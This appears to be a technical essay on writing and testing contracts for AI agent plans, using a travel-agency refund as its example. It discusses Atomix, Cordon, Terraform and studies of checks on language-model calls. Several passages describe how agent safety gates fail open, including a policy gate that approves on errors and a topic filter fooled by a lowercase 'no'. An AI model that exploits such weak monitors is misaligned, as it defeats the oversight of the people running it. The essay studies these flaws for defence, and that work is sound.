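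A plan could wait for `cancelled` while the airline is still processing the cancellation. Waiting would not help with `fee_read`, because a fee of €90 is unlikely to fall to €60. Each wait needs a deadline, after which the plan treats the clause as failed. Unless the plan has exclusive use of the booking, waiting achieves little, because the employee could restore the booking just after the condition became true.

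#### Locks

A lock provides exclusive use by making everyone else wait. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) compared locks with other methods in a similar case. Four agents worked on the same retail order, some trying to cancel it and others trying to change its address. Each agent read the order, paused as if to plan, and then wrote its change. The table gives averages over 100 runs. The last column comes from a separate test in which the agents worked on different orders.

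| Method | Conflicting changes per run | Wait, same order | Wait, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4.97 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Lock during each call | 4.91 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Lock during the whole task | 0 | 112 ms | 45 ms |
| Recheck before writing | 0 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Atomix | 0 | 0 ms | 0 ms |

Locking each call was almost useless because agents released the lock between reading and writing. Locking the whole task worked, but it also delayed agents that had no conflict. With a real language model in place of the artificial pause, this lock blocks the other agents for an entire model call, which took about 700 milliseconds in a related test. The wait might annoy the agency's employee, and the lock works only if the employee's software respects it.

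#### Writes that depend on a version

Rechecking before writing avoids the wait. Each record carries a version number that rises with every change. For example, an agent reads a booking at version 7 and asks the system to change it only if the version is still 7. The system checks the number and makes the change in one operation, so nobody else can change the booking between the two steps.

If the version has changed, the agent has to reread the record and reconsider. In the test with a real model, this method rejected three writes per run with four agents and seven per run with eight agents. Mohammadi and colleagues counted no rejected writes for Atomix, although it also restarts a task if another task has changed something the first one read.

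A rejected write can be the right result. Wang scores whether an agent reached its goal separately from whether it acted correctly, so an agent that stops at a version conflict can act correctly even though it changes nothing. In Wang's tests, interfaces that make an action's effects explicit cut the rate of unsafe changes by 50 percentage points.

The refund has a further complication, because the status is in the agency's reservation system and the money is with the payment company. The payment company can't test the booking's version number. The agency can get around this by making the conditional change in its own system first:

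1. If the booking is still at version 7, change its status from "cancelled" to "refund in progress".
2. Refund €180.
3. Change the status to "refunded".

This works if the reservation system refuses to restore a booking while a refund is in progress. The employee then sees the reason and can ask the customer to wait. If the agent crashes after the first step, the booking stays blocked, so staff need a list of bookings that have been blocked for too long. They should check the payment records before unblocking one.

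### Effects that the agency can't take back

If the agent emails the confirmation to the wrong address, a postcondition can detect the mistake, but the recipient may have already read the message. Other effects are only partly reversible, and the agency can offset them with a later action, called a compensation.

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a way of organising compensations, which they called a saga. A saga divides a long task into smaller transactions T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, each with a compensation C₁, C₂, C₃. If T₃ fails, the system runs

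T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁

so that it offsets the latest completed step first. Mohammadi and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. If the agent has reserved the hotel and the car but can't get the flight, it cancels both reservations. The hotel may charge a fee for that.

A compensation rarely restores the original situation. For the refund plan, the options look like this:

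| Step | Compensation | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the booking | Book the same flight again | The seat has gone or costs more |
| Refund €180 | Charge the customer €180 | The customer refuses or the charge fails |
| Email the customer | Send a correction | The customer has already acted on the first email |

Each compensation is also a step that can fail, so it needs its own contract. It usually can't restore everything to how it was before, so its postcondition has to describe an acceptable result, such as "the customer has an equivalent seat at no extra cost".

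#### Doing the risky steps last

A better order of steps reduces the need for compensation. Before it cancels anything, the agent can read the fare rules, check that the card is still valid, and draft the email. If the payment service can preview a refund without making it, the agency may also find out about an expired card in time to stop.

When a plan has several irreversible steps, some must come before others. The cancellation has to come before the refund, and the refund can fail even after a successful preview, so the plan still needs a way to pass the case to staff.

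#### Atomix and the held email

Atomix handles each action according to whether the agency can undo it or delay it.

| Kind of effect | Example | While the task runs | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Hotel reservation | The tool acts at once | Atomix runs the compensation |
| Easy to delay | Change to a local file | Atomix stores the change | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Email or bank transfer | Atomix holds the call | The tool never receives it |

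When the agent finishes, Atomix closes the task to further actions and waits until no earlier task can still change the same records. It then releases whatever it has held. Atomix doesn't check whether the actions are sensible, but developers can add a test that runs just before the release. The agency could evaluate its plan's contract in that test.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with a task that should fail before its email goes out. They ran 100 trials for each of five causes of failure, including a broken tool and a timeout.

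| Method | Emails that went out anyway |
|---|---|
| No protection | 100% |
| Saga with compensations | 80% |
| Restore a checkpoint and try again | 40% |
| Atomix | 0% |
| Atomix with the email labelled reversible | 60% |

In a matching test where the task succeeded, every method delivered all 500 emails. The zero for Atomix is unsurprising, since it holds every email until the task has succeeded. Two other methods also reached zero, using code written specially for the email tool. The last row is more informative because it shows that the protection depends on somebody labelling each tool correctly, and that a wrong label removes most of it.

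On 30 retail tasks in which each call had a 30% chance of a fault, Atomix completed 57% without leftover or duplicate effects. Restoring a checkpoint achieved 53%, one task fewer than Atomix, and six other alternatives achieved at most 7%. In a combined test of faults, conflicts and irreversible messages, three alternatives did about as well as Atomix. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that Atomix is still preferable to them because it avoids waiting, rejected writes and the extra code that each tool would otherwise need.

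Holding an action also means that the agent receives the reply "queued" instead of the tool's real answer, so the plan can't check the refund's postcondition until after the release. If Atomix holds a refund and its confirmation email together, it releases them one after the other. If the email goes first, it can confirm a refund that then fails. The agency should put the email in a second task that starts once the payment records show the refund.

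Releasing the refund and the email in the right order can't guarantee that both happen, because the refund may succeed and the email may then fail. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no program coordinating two independent services can ensure that either both actions happen or neither does, unless the services themselves support it. Atomix can stop after the failure and record which actions went through.

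#### Cordon and the whole task

Cordon also holds outgoing actions until the end, but it mainly checks whether the actions are acceptable in combination. Chen and colleagues describe an agent investigating a computer outage that reads a log containing a secret key, summarises the log, and prepares to post the summary to a chat channel. Each step looks reasonable by itself. Cordon records that the message derives from the log, so it can block the message even if the key no longer appears in its original form.

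Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows that each end in a harmful effect. An agent without protection caused the effect in all 45, and Cordon stopped all 45 in time. Stand-ins for nine existing kinds of defence, each tested on five of the workflows, stopped 14 in total and detected another five too late. The test favours Cordon, because its designers chose the workflows to exercise the kinds of risk that its rules cover. On ordinary tasks from two benchmarks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it, scoring 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on one, and 100% in both cases on the other.

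In 15 trials with a deliberately bad step, Cordon undid the file changes without leaving any unwanted differences, and the agent could continue every time. Git's command for restoring files left a median of 73 differences, because it ignores files that Git doesn't track. A combination of Git commands removed most of these differences but didn't restore changed file permissions, and the agent could continue in 12 of the 15 trials. Cordon's full recovery took a median of 179 milliseconds, compared with 100 to 111 for the Git methods.

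Neither system can undo an email once it has been sent. In that case, Cordon keeps a record for people to act on, and after a crash it resends the message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Both systems also depend on every action passing through them, so they can't control changes a tool makes on its own, as the payment company does with its loyalty points.

### Terraform, where plans already carry conditions

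Engineers have used plans with preconditions and postconditions for several years in Terraform, HashiCorp's program for managing infrastructure such as servers and networks. A user writes a configuration that describes what should exist. Terraform compares it with what does exist and proposes a plan of changes, which the user can review before Terraform applies it. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that other changes made after a preview can alter the plan's effect, so a user who has reviewed an early preview should also check the final plan.

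HashiCorp's *Custom Conditions* recommends preconditions for assumptions and postconditions for guarantees. This shortened example creates a server from a disk image:

```
resource "aws_instance" "example" {
  ami = data.aws_ami.example.id
  lifecycle {
    precondition {
      condition = data.aws_ami.example.architecture == "x86_64"
    }
    postcondition {
      condition = self.public_dns != ""
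    }
  }
}
```

The precondition requires an image for the right kind of processor. The postcondition requires the new server to have a public network name, which it gets only if the user has set up the network correctly. A third kind of condition, the check block, tests the infrastructure as a whole, for example by requesting a page from a website.

| Condition | When Terraform evaluates it | What happens if it fails |
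|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Before the change, and during planning if it knows the values | Terraform doesn't make the change |
| Postcondition | After planning the change if it knows the values, otherwise after making it | A change already made stays, and Terraform stops before anything that depends on it |
| Check block | At the end of planning or applying | Terraform prints a warning and continues |

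Terraform evaluates each condition as early as it can. It can check an image's processor type during planning if the image already exists. But Amazon's cloud service assigns an identifier to a server's main disk only when the server starts, so Terraform can't check a condition that uses this identifier until then. Terraform therefore often has the least information when it first creates something, and can check the same condition earlier on later runs. An AI plan for one customer is usually a first run. The fare can be checked in advance, but a refund's reference number can't be checked until the refund exists.

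#### What a failure leaves in place

A failed postcondition leaves the new server running. More generally, HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration* explains that Terraform doesn't automatically reverse a partly completed plan. Terraform reports the error, records the changes it has made, releases its lock and exits. The user then fixes the cause and applies a new plan, which starts from what now exists.

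Stopping a plan can be the wrong response to a failed condition that depends on many things outside the plan. HashiCorp's *Checks* describes a postcondition that requires a website to respond normally. If the site goes down, the postcondition fails during planning and blocks every later plan, including one that might repair the site. HashiCorp therefore recommends a check block for this case and reserves postconditions for guarantees about a single resource. HashiCorp's *check block reference* adds that even an error in fetching the data for a check becomes a warning. Similarly, an agency could stop a plan over a wrong refund total without letting a slow website prevent staff from correcting a refund.

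#### Stale plans and outside changes

Terraform also uses version numbers to reject old plans. According to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, Terraform keeps a file with its own record of what exists and gives each new version a higher serial number. A saved plan includes the serial number it was based on, and Terraform refuses to apply the plan if the number has changed. This rule also stops a user from rerunning a half-finished plan. In *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, a user reports that a plan became stale while Terraform was applying it and remained stale after the apply failed.

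The serial number covers only changes that Terraform has recorded. In HashiCorp's tutorial, the user saves a plan to put a file into a storage bucket, then deletes the bucket through Amazon's own tools. Terraform's record doesn't change, so Terraform accepts the plan, and the error appears only when Amazon rejects the upload. A version check that covered only the agent's own notes could likewise miss the change when the employee restores a booking.

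Terraform relies on frames too. An older version of HashiCorp's *Resource Lifecycle* requires the code that carries out a change to apply it exactly as planned "and do nothing else". That code receives the current state and the planned change but not the user's configuration, which makes it harder for it to alter the plan.

Too little access can also lead a system to repeat an action. A HashiCorp support article describes credentials that let Terraform create a resource but not read it. Some services return "not found" for an unauthorised request, so Terraform treats the resource as missing and plans to create it again. An agency that lets its agent issue refunds but not read the refund records could pay the same refund twice.

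When somebody changes a resource outside Terraform, Terraform normally plans to change it back to match the configuration. That makes sense for an accidental edit to a server, but an engineer may have made the change on purpose during an emergency. Terraform has another mode that accepts such changes into its records. A travel agent's software needs a similar choice, because software that always restored the planned state would cancel the seat the employee had just given back to the customer.

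## Judging whether a set of contracts is good enough

In HashiCorp's example, a new server passes its postcondition if it has a public network name, even if it runs the wrong software. A refund contract can be just as easy to satisfy. Suppose its only postcondition is "the payment service returned a confirmation number". If the service returns a number for every request it accepts, the postcondition is true whether the agent pays €18, €180 or €1,800. Counting the plan's checks would not reveal this weakness, because every payment is still followed by a check.

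### Counting checks

Weng and colleagues measured how misleading such a count can be. In the agent programs they studied, 82% of the places where the code calls a language model had checks in ordinary code both before and after the call, but only 5.3% of these call sites (26 of 492) met every requirement of the call's job.

Finding this out required an independent list of what each call site should check. A missing check leaves no trace in the code, and an analyst who reads the program first tends to overlook whatever the programmer overlooked. Four AI agents therefore divided the work, with restrictions on what each could see.

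| Agent | What it saw | What it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The call site and the program around it | A description of the call's job |
| Derivation | Only that description | The expected contract |
| Extraction | Only the code | The contract that the code implements |
| Comparison | The description and both contracts | A verdict on each expected constraint |

The specification agent had to describe the job without describing how the program currently does it. Each statement had to stay true even if somebody replaced the prompt, the reply format and all the existing checks. "Work out the price minus the cancellation fee" would pass, but "put the amount in the field `refund_eur`" would not.

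The derivation agent could add a constraint only if omitting it would lead to a concrete failure, it rejected no legitimate result, and the other constraints didn't already imply it. These rules kept the expected contracts short, with a median of four constraints per job. Human reviewers checked the agents' work, and those who judged the expected contracts didn't see the code either.

Across all the programs, the expected contracts contained 2,699 constraints, and 63% were unmet. The examples in this table show how the verdicts apply to the travel agency.

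| Verdict | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 37% | The code compares every refund with the amount owed |
| Partial | 39% | The code compares the amounts, but not when a refund follows a retry |
| Missing | 15% | Nothing checks which card gets the money |
| Conflicting | 5% | The code approves the refund when it can't read the fee |
| Misplaced | 4% | The prompt states a limit that the code should enforce |

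Postconditions did worst, with 72% unmet, compared with 62% of preconditions and 47% of the constraints on the request itself. The programs enforced nearly all of their existing postconditions in code, but those checks mostly tested the form of a reply, such as whether the program could parse it. They often didn't test whether the content was acceptable, for example whether the model had chosen one of the available actions. Surveys of ordinary software found a similar preference for easy clauses.

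The 5.3% figure makes the programs look worse than the 63% figure does, because one unmet constraint fails a whole site. A program that met each constraint 90% of the time would satisfy a five-constraint contract only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), if the failures were independent. The median site satisfied one third of its contract, which is probably a fairer summary but still a poor result. Sites whose output decides what the program does next did no better. Of these, 91% had checks on both sides of the call, but only 5.8% met their whole contract.

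Expected contracts also depend on judgement, and Weng and colleagues accept that other analysts might have written somewhat different ones. The specification agent had seen the code, so it could have passed on some of the programmer's choices. The reviewers flagged 48 descriptions for this reason, but excluding them changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point. The effect of running all four agents on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is harder to rule out. If that model tends to omit a certain kind of constraint, the expected contracts will lack it throughout, and the true share of unmet constraints will be higher than reported.

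### Checks that approve when they fail

Some of the checks in the 82% approve an action when they break down. Gemini CLI, a coding agent, has an optional gate that uses a model to check whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The model should answer "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". The code treats an empty or unreadable reply, or a failed request, as "allow", and five of the six routes through the gate end in approval.

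Two later guards would have blocked the call if the gate had reported an error, but the gate had turned the error into an ordinary approval. Failures of this kind accounted for 44% of the conflicting verdicts.

STORM, a program that researches and writes articles, has a gate with a similar flaw. It prompts a model to judge whether a topic is appropriate and to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No". The code rejects the topic only if the answer begins with "No", so it accepts the topic if the model answers with a lowercase "no".

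An agency can look for this fault by breaking each check on purpose in a test environment. It could disconnect the fare system, return an empty fee, or return a fee of "sixty", and see in each case whether the monitor lets the refund through. A clause that approves the refund in any of these cases shouldn't count as a check on the fee.

### How many of the gaps mattered

Most of the missing checks had no effect on security. Weng and colleagues traced each of the 1,697 unmet constraints through the program to see whether a bad reply from the model could reach code that would act on it.

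| What they found | Unmet constraints |
|---|---|
| The constraint applied before the model replied | 716 |
| Another check stopped the bad value or limited it to a safe range | 303 |
| The gap was harmless for some other reason, such as nothing using the value | 388 |
| A bad reply could cause harm, but this constraint would not have helped | 176 |
| Enforcing this constraint would have prevented or limited the harm | 114 |

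The last row is 7% of the total. The study defined harm narrowly, so this figure doesn't show that an agency can leave out the other 93% of its clauses. The definition excluded gaps that could only make a run fail or lower the quality of its result. A refund that is €30 too low because the model misread the fare rules might fall into that category, although the customer would count it as harm.

The figure is more useful for deciding which clauses to write first. Among cases where a bad reply could cause harm, failing to check that a proposed action was on offer mattered in 23 of 26, while failing to check the content of a reply mattered in only 20 of 81. The agency should start with clauses that limit which tools the agent may call and with which arguments.

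Weng and colleagues triggered 38 problems on running systems, and their code changes completely removed only 23 of them. Some of the others needed a judgement about meaning that a simple test can't make.

### Whether stronger contracts find more faults

The call-site study shows that contracts are incomplete, but not how many errors better ones would find. In *What Good Are Strong Specifications?*, Polikarpova, Furia and colleagues (2012) tested this on 21 classes from EiffelBase, a library of data structures such as lists and tables that Eiffel programmers had used for more than 20 years. They left the code unchanged, kept nearly all the existing preconditions, and replaced the postconditions and invariants with stronger ones.

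A routine that inserts one list into another at a marked position shows the difference. Its original postcondition required that the new length be the sum of the old lengths and that the marker not move. Inserting "un" before the first letter of "fold" should give "unfold", but the routine produced "funold". Both words have six letters and the marker hadn't moved, so the original postcondition held. The stronger version specified the entire resulting sequence, so the wrong output violated it.

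Polikarpova and colleagues then ran a program that calls routines at random and reports every broken clause. It generated nearly 87 million test cases over 1,680 hours, divided equally between the two versions.

| | Original contracts | Stronger contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found in the code | 48 | 103 |
| Of these, found only with these contracts | 7 | 62 |
| Faults found in the contracts themselves | 15 | 0 |
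| Length of contracts relative to code | 0.20 | 0.46 |

The library's developers confirmed 107 of the 110 distinct code faults. The original contracts could not have detected the 62 extra faults however long the tests ran. Clauses generated by a tool, many of them from frame annotations, exposed 11 of the faults. Writing the stronger contracts took one person about five weeks, including the preliminary testing used to correct them.

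The 15 wrong clauses show that even an established contract can be wrong. Checking the stronger contracts also hid one fault, because a query they used had a side effect that repaired a broken invariant before the test could report it. A query that refreshed the agency's booking records could hide a stale status in the same way.

There are several reasons to expect less from a refund contract. A list has an exact mathematical description and sits entirely in the program's memory, whereas a refund depends on other companies' systems. The experiment also relied on millions of repeated runs, many of which would never occur in normal use. It provides little evidence about stronger preconditions, because the researchers deliberately left most of those unchanged. The general finding probably still applies, because a clause that states the whole result can reject errors that a clause about only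 its size can't.

#### Experiments with programmers

It is less clear that writing checks helps people produce better programs. In *A detailed Description of two controlled Experiments concerning the Usefulness of Assertions*, Müller, Typke and Hagner (2002) gave programming tasks to 22 computer science graduate students.

Nine of them worked on a program that differentiates mathematical formulas. Each student did one task with assertions and another without. One task was to add the chain rule to the program, and the other was to write two new functions for editing text. Adding the chain rule took an average of 271 minutes with assertions and 398 without, but with so few students, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.55).

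Müller and colleagues then divided each student's time by the same student's time on a training exercise, to allow for differences in speed. The advantage was clearer on this measure (p = 0.063). They called it significant, but it misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Assertions seemed to make work on the new functions slightly slower, but that difference could also easily have been due to chance.

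The other 13 students rewrote the main part of a Java library for graphs. Seven worked with assertions, while six got the same information in English comments. When the students first declared their programs finished, the programs written with assertions were more reliable, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.112). After a round of corrections, the two groups' programs were almost equally reliable.

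This comparison therefore tests whether a machine-checkable condition is better than the same condition in prose, not whether it is better than no specification. An agency that already has a written refund policy faces a similar choice. But one student who was supposed to use assertions wrote none, and one in the other group added his own. By the researchers' calculation, the two experiments had only a 41% and a 52% chance of detecting even a large effect, so the lack of a clear result isn't evidence that assertions don't help.

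Their conclusion about effort also depends on how they describe the Java task. The technical report treats it as writing new software, which fits its claim that assertions save time on existing programs and add a little time on new ones. But their conference paper, *Two controlled Experiments concerning the Usefulness of Assertions*, says the task required a deeper understanding of the existing program. If the task was work on an existing program, the extra time the students took counts against the claim.

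The technical report also describes a 1990 experiment by Nancy Leveson and others. It compared checks inside a program with voting, in which several independently written versions of the program run and the majority answer is used. The two methods found the same number of faults, but not the same ones. The checks exposed some faults that voting had missed on a million random inputs. Programmers differed greatly in how well they wrote and placed the checks, and some checks introduced new faults.

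In Leveson's experiment, checks based only on the specification worked less well than those checks combined with ones based on the code. This suggests a limit to writing contracts without seeing the program. Somebody who has never read the refund tool's code is well placed to notice a promise that its programmer forgot, but they won't know about the tool's €327.67 limit. An agency could first write its clauses from the refund policy and then ask somebody who knows the tool to add to them.

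#### Evidence from real projects

Field studies cover far more code than these experiments, but they can't easily separate cause from effect. In *A Practical Approach to Programming With Assertions*, Rosenblum (1995) studied a tool he had developed for adding assertions to C programs. According to Müller and colleagues, he showed that assertions could find almost 75% of the faults he observed. However, programmers would not necessarily have written those assertions in advance.

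Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Ball (2006), in *Assessing the Relationship between Software Assertions and Code Quality*, examined two commercial components at Microsoft whose developers used assertions systematically. Files with more assertions per line had fewer faults per line. The assertions might have reduced the faults, but careful developers might also have written both more assertions and better code.

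Later results give some support to that second explanation. Kochhar and Lo's *Revisiting Assert Use in GitHub Projects* summarises a study by Casalnuovo and others, which found that assertions in C and C++ programs had only a small effect on bug density and that developers often added them to code they already knew well. *Assert use and defectiveness in industrial code*, by Hall, Shippey and colleagues, reports only limited support for a similar relationship between assertions and bugs in two telecom systems.

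Counts can still be somewhat informative. One paper, whose data is on the page *Assertions Study*, found a strong correlation between the number of assertions in test suites and the suites' effectiveness. But an agency can't learn from a correlation across many suites whether its own refund contract would reject a payment to the wrong card.

### Testing the clauses with wrong outcomes

The agency can find that out directly by inventing wrong outcomes and counting how many its clauses reject. Software testers do something similar when they plant small faults in a program to see whether their tests notice. Endres and colleagues used the same idea to score the postconditions that GPT-4 wrote. For a plan, it is easier to change the records than the program:

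1. Copy the readings from a correct run, both before and after each step.
2. Change them to show what the records would contain if something had gone wrong.
3. Evaluate every clause on the changed readings, without calling any tool that acts.
4. Divide the number of wrong outcomes that the clauses reject by the number tried.

This is more reliable than asking someone to read the clauses and judge them. *OASIs Oracle Assessment and Improvement Tool* cites evidence that people mistook between 26.1% and 58.6% of incorrect invariants for correct ones.

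These are the results for five wrong outcomes of the plan to cancel a €240 booking and refund €180. "Value clauses" means the refund contract's preconditions, postconditions and cap, but not its frame clause.

| Wrong outcome | What the records show | Confirmation number returned | Value clauses | Value clauses and frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | Refund total of €150 | Accepts | `refunded` rejects | Reject |
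| Wrong card | €180 paid to a stranger's card | Accepts | `same_card` rejects | Reject |
| Double refund | Refund total of €360 | Accepts | `refunded` and `capped` reject | Reject |
| Booking not cancelled | Booking still active when the refund starts | Accepts | `cancelled` rejects | Reject |
| Another booking cancelled as well | Both bookings cancelled | Accepts | Accept | Reject |
| **Rejected** | | **0 of 5** | **4 of 5** | **5 of 5** |

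Checking for a confirmation number rejects none of these runs because every run returns one. The value clauses miss the fifth outcome, in which the agent cancels a stranger's booking as well as the customer's, because they check only the customer's own booking. The `cancelled` clause would have rejected the run if the agent had cancelled the stranger's booking *instead of* the customer's.

A frame clause can catch the cancellation of the other booking only if it covers the step where the cancellation happens. The refund step's frame clause compares the records just before the refund with the records just after. The agent has already cancelled the other booking by then, so the comparison doesn't show the cancellation. The agency needs a frame clause on the cancellation step, or on the whole plan so that it covers both steps.

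The test can also show which clauses are doing the work. Removing `same_card` lowers the score to four, because no other clause tests the card. Removing `capped` changes nothing. In fact it can't matter for this step, because `room_left` and `refunded` together already imply it:

old total + 180 ≤ 240 ∧ new total = old total + 180 ⇒ new total ≤ 240

The agency should still keep the cap, since it applies at every checkpoint. If a later step paid the same customer €100 as an apology, the refund total would reach €280, and only `capped` would reject it. A clause may seem useless only because the list lacks the outcome it was written for.

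Recording when each rejection happens is also useful. The clause on cancellation stops the plan before any money moves, but `refunded` and `same_card` report an error only after the payment. The agency could check the amount and card in the agent's request before sending it, but it would still need both postconditions in case the payment service didn't do what the agent requested.

#### A perfect score on an easy list

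A score of five out of five shows only that the contract rejects these five mistakes. People tend to invent the errors they had in mind when they wrote the clauses. For example, a mistaken refund of 180 Swedish kronor, worth less than €20, raises the refund total by 180, goes to the right card and changes no other record. If the query for the refund total returns only a number, the contract accepts this refund. The agency has to add a clause that checks that the refund is in the same currency as the original charge.

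Somebody who hasn't seen the contract is more likely to think of the kronor. The agency could borrow Weng and colleagues' method by giving a coworker or a different model only a description of the job and asking how it could go wrong. Past complaints are another good source, because they include mistakes nobody expected.

The same method would help check the rules a company derives from its written policy. For example, trying a $100 payment for a delayed flight would expose the gap in Soteria's compensation rules in a few minutes.

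Some wrong outcomes will pass every clause that the agency can check on the day of the refund. For example, the bank may later return a payment because the customer has closed the account. The agency should keep such cases on the list, mark them as undetectable on that day, and separately test the query it runs later to find returned payments.

A comparison with no contract at all is also useful. *An Empirical Evaluation of Assertions as Oracles* planted faults in Java programs and compared the failures that assertions detected with those that Java detected without them. If the payment service already rejects refunds larger than the original charge, it would stop the €360 refund without the refund contract, which then deserves less credit for that row. The agency may still want to keep the clause in case the service changes.

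### Testing the clauses with correct outcomes

A contract whose only clause is "false" would reject all five wrong outcomes, but also every correct refund. *OASIs Oracle Assessment and Improvement Tool* therefore requires an assertion to reject every faulty state and accept every correct one. It also cites evidence that people misclassified between 9.1% and 31.7% of correct invariants as incorrect.

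The procedure is the same as before, but this time the agency changes the readings to show unusual outcomes that are still acceptable.

| Possibly correct outcome | What the contract does |
|---|---|
| €180 goes to the original card and nothing else changes | Accepts |
| The customer had already received €50 as an apology | Accepts, because 50 + 180 = 230 |
| The customer had already received €70 as an apology | `room_left` rejects, because 70 + 180 = 250 |
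| The original card has expired and the money goes to its replacement | `same_card` rejects |
| An employee cancels another customer's booking during the run | The frame clause rejects if it compares all bookings |

The contract may be right to reject the €70 case. If the agency wants no customer to get back more than €240 for any reason, the case belongs on the other list. If apologies should be counted separately, the cap and `room_left` need to exclude them. Whoever wrote "never more than €240" may not have considered the question, and it is better to settle it before a customer is waiting for the money.

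The expired card does require a change to the contract. A better version of `same_card` would accept either the original card or a card that the bank has registered as its replacement. Deleting the clause would let the contract accept a payment to a stranger's card. The agency should rerun the list of wrong outcomes after every change, because a relaxed clause may miss an error that it used to catch.

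The employee's cancellation is harder to handle. The frame clause could exclude changes made under other people's accounts, which would remove the false alarm. But if the reservation system carried out some of the agent's changes under its own account, the clause would exclude those too. The choice depends on how well the system's log identifies who made each change, which the agency can test by making a few changes itself.

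This contract accepts only two of the five outcomes, but it wouldn't necessarily reject 60% of real refunds, because most customers get their money back on the original card and have never had an apology payment. The agency can estimate the actual rate by applying the contract to the logged readings from last month's refunds. If 20 out of 1,000 were correct refunds to replacement cards, `same_card` would have sent those 20 customers to staff unnecessarily.

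The logs are less useful for estimating how many errors the contract would miss, because a refund that looks correct in the records may be an error that no customer has reported yet. When a customer reports a wrong refund, the agency should add the case to the list of wrong outcomes and check whether any clause rejects it.
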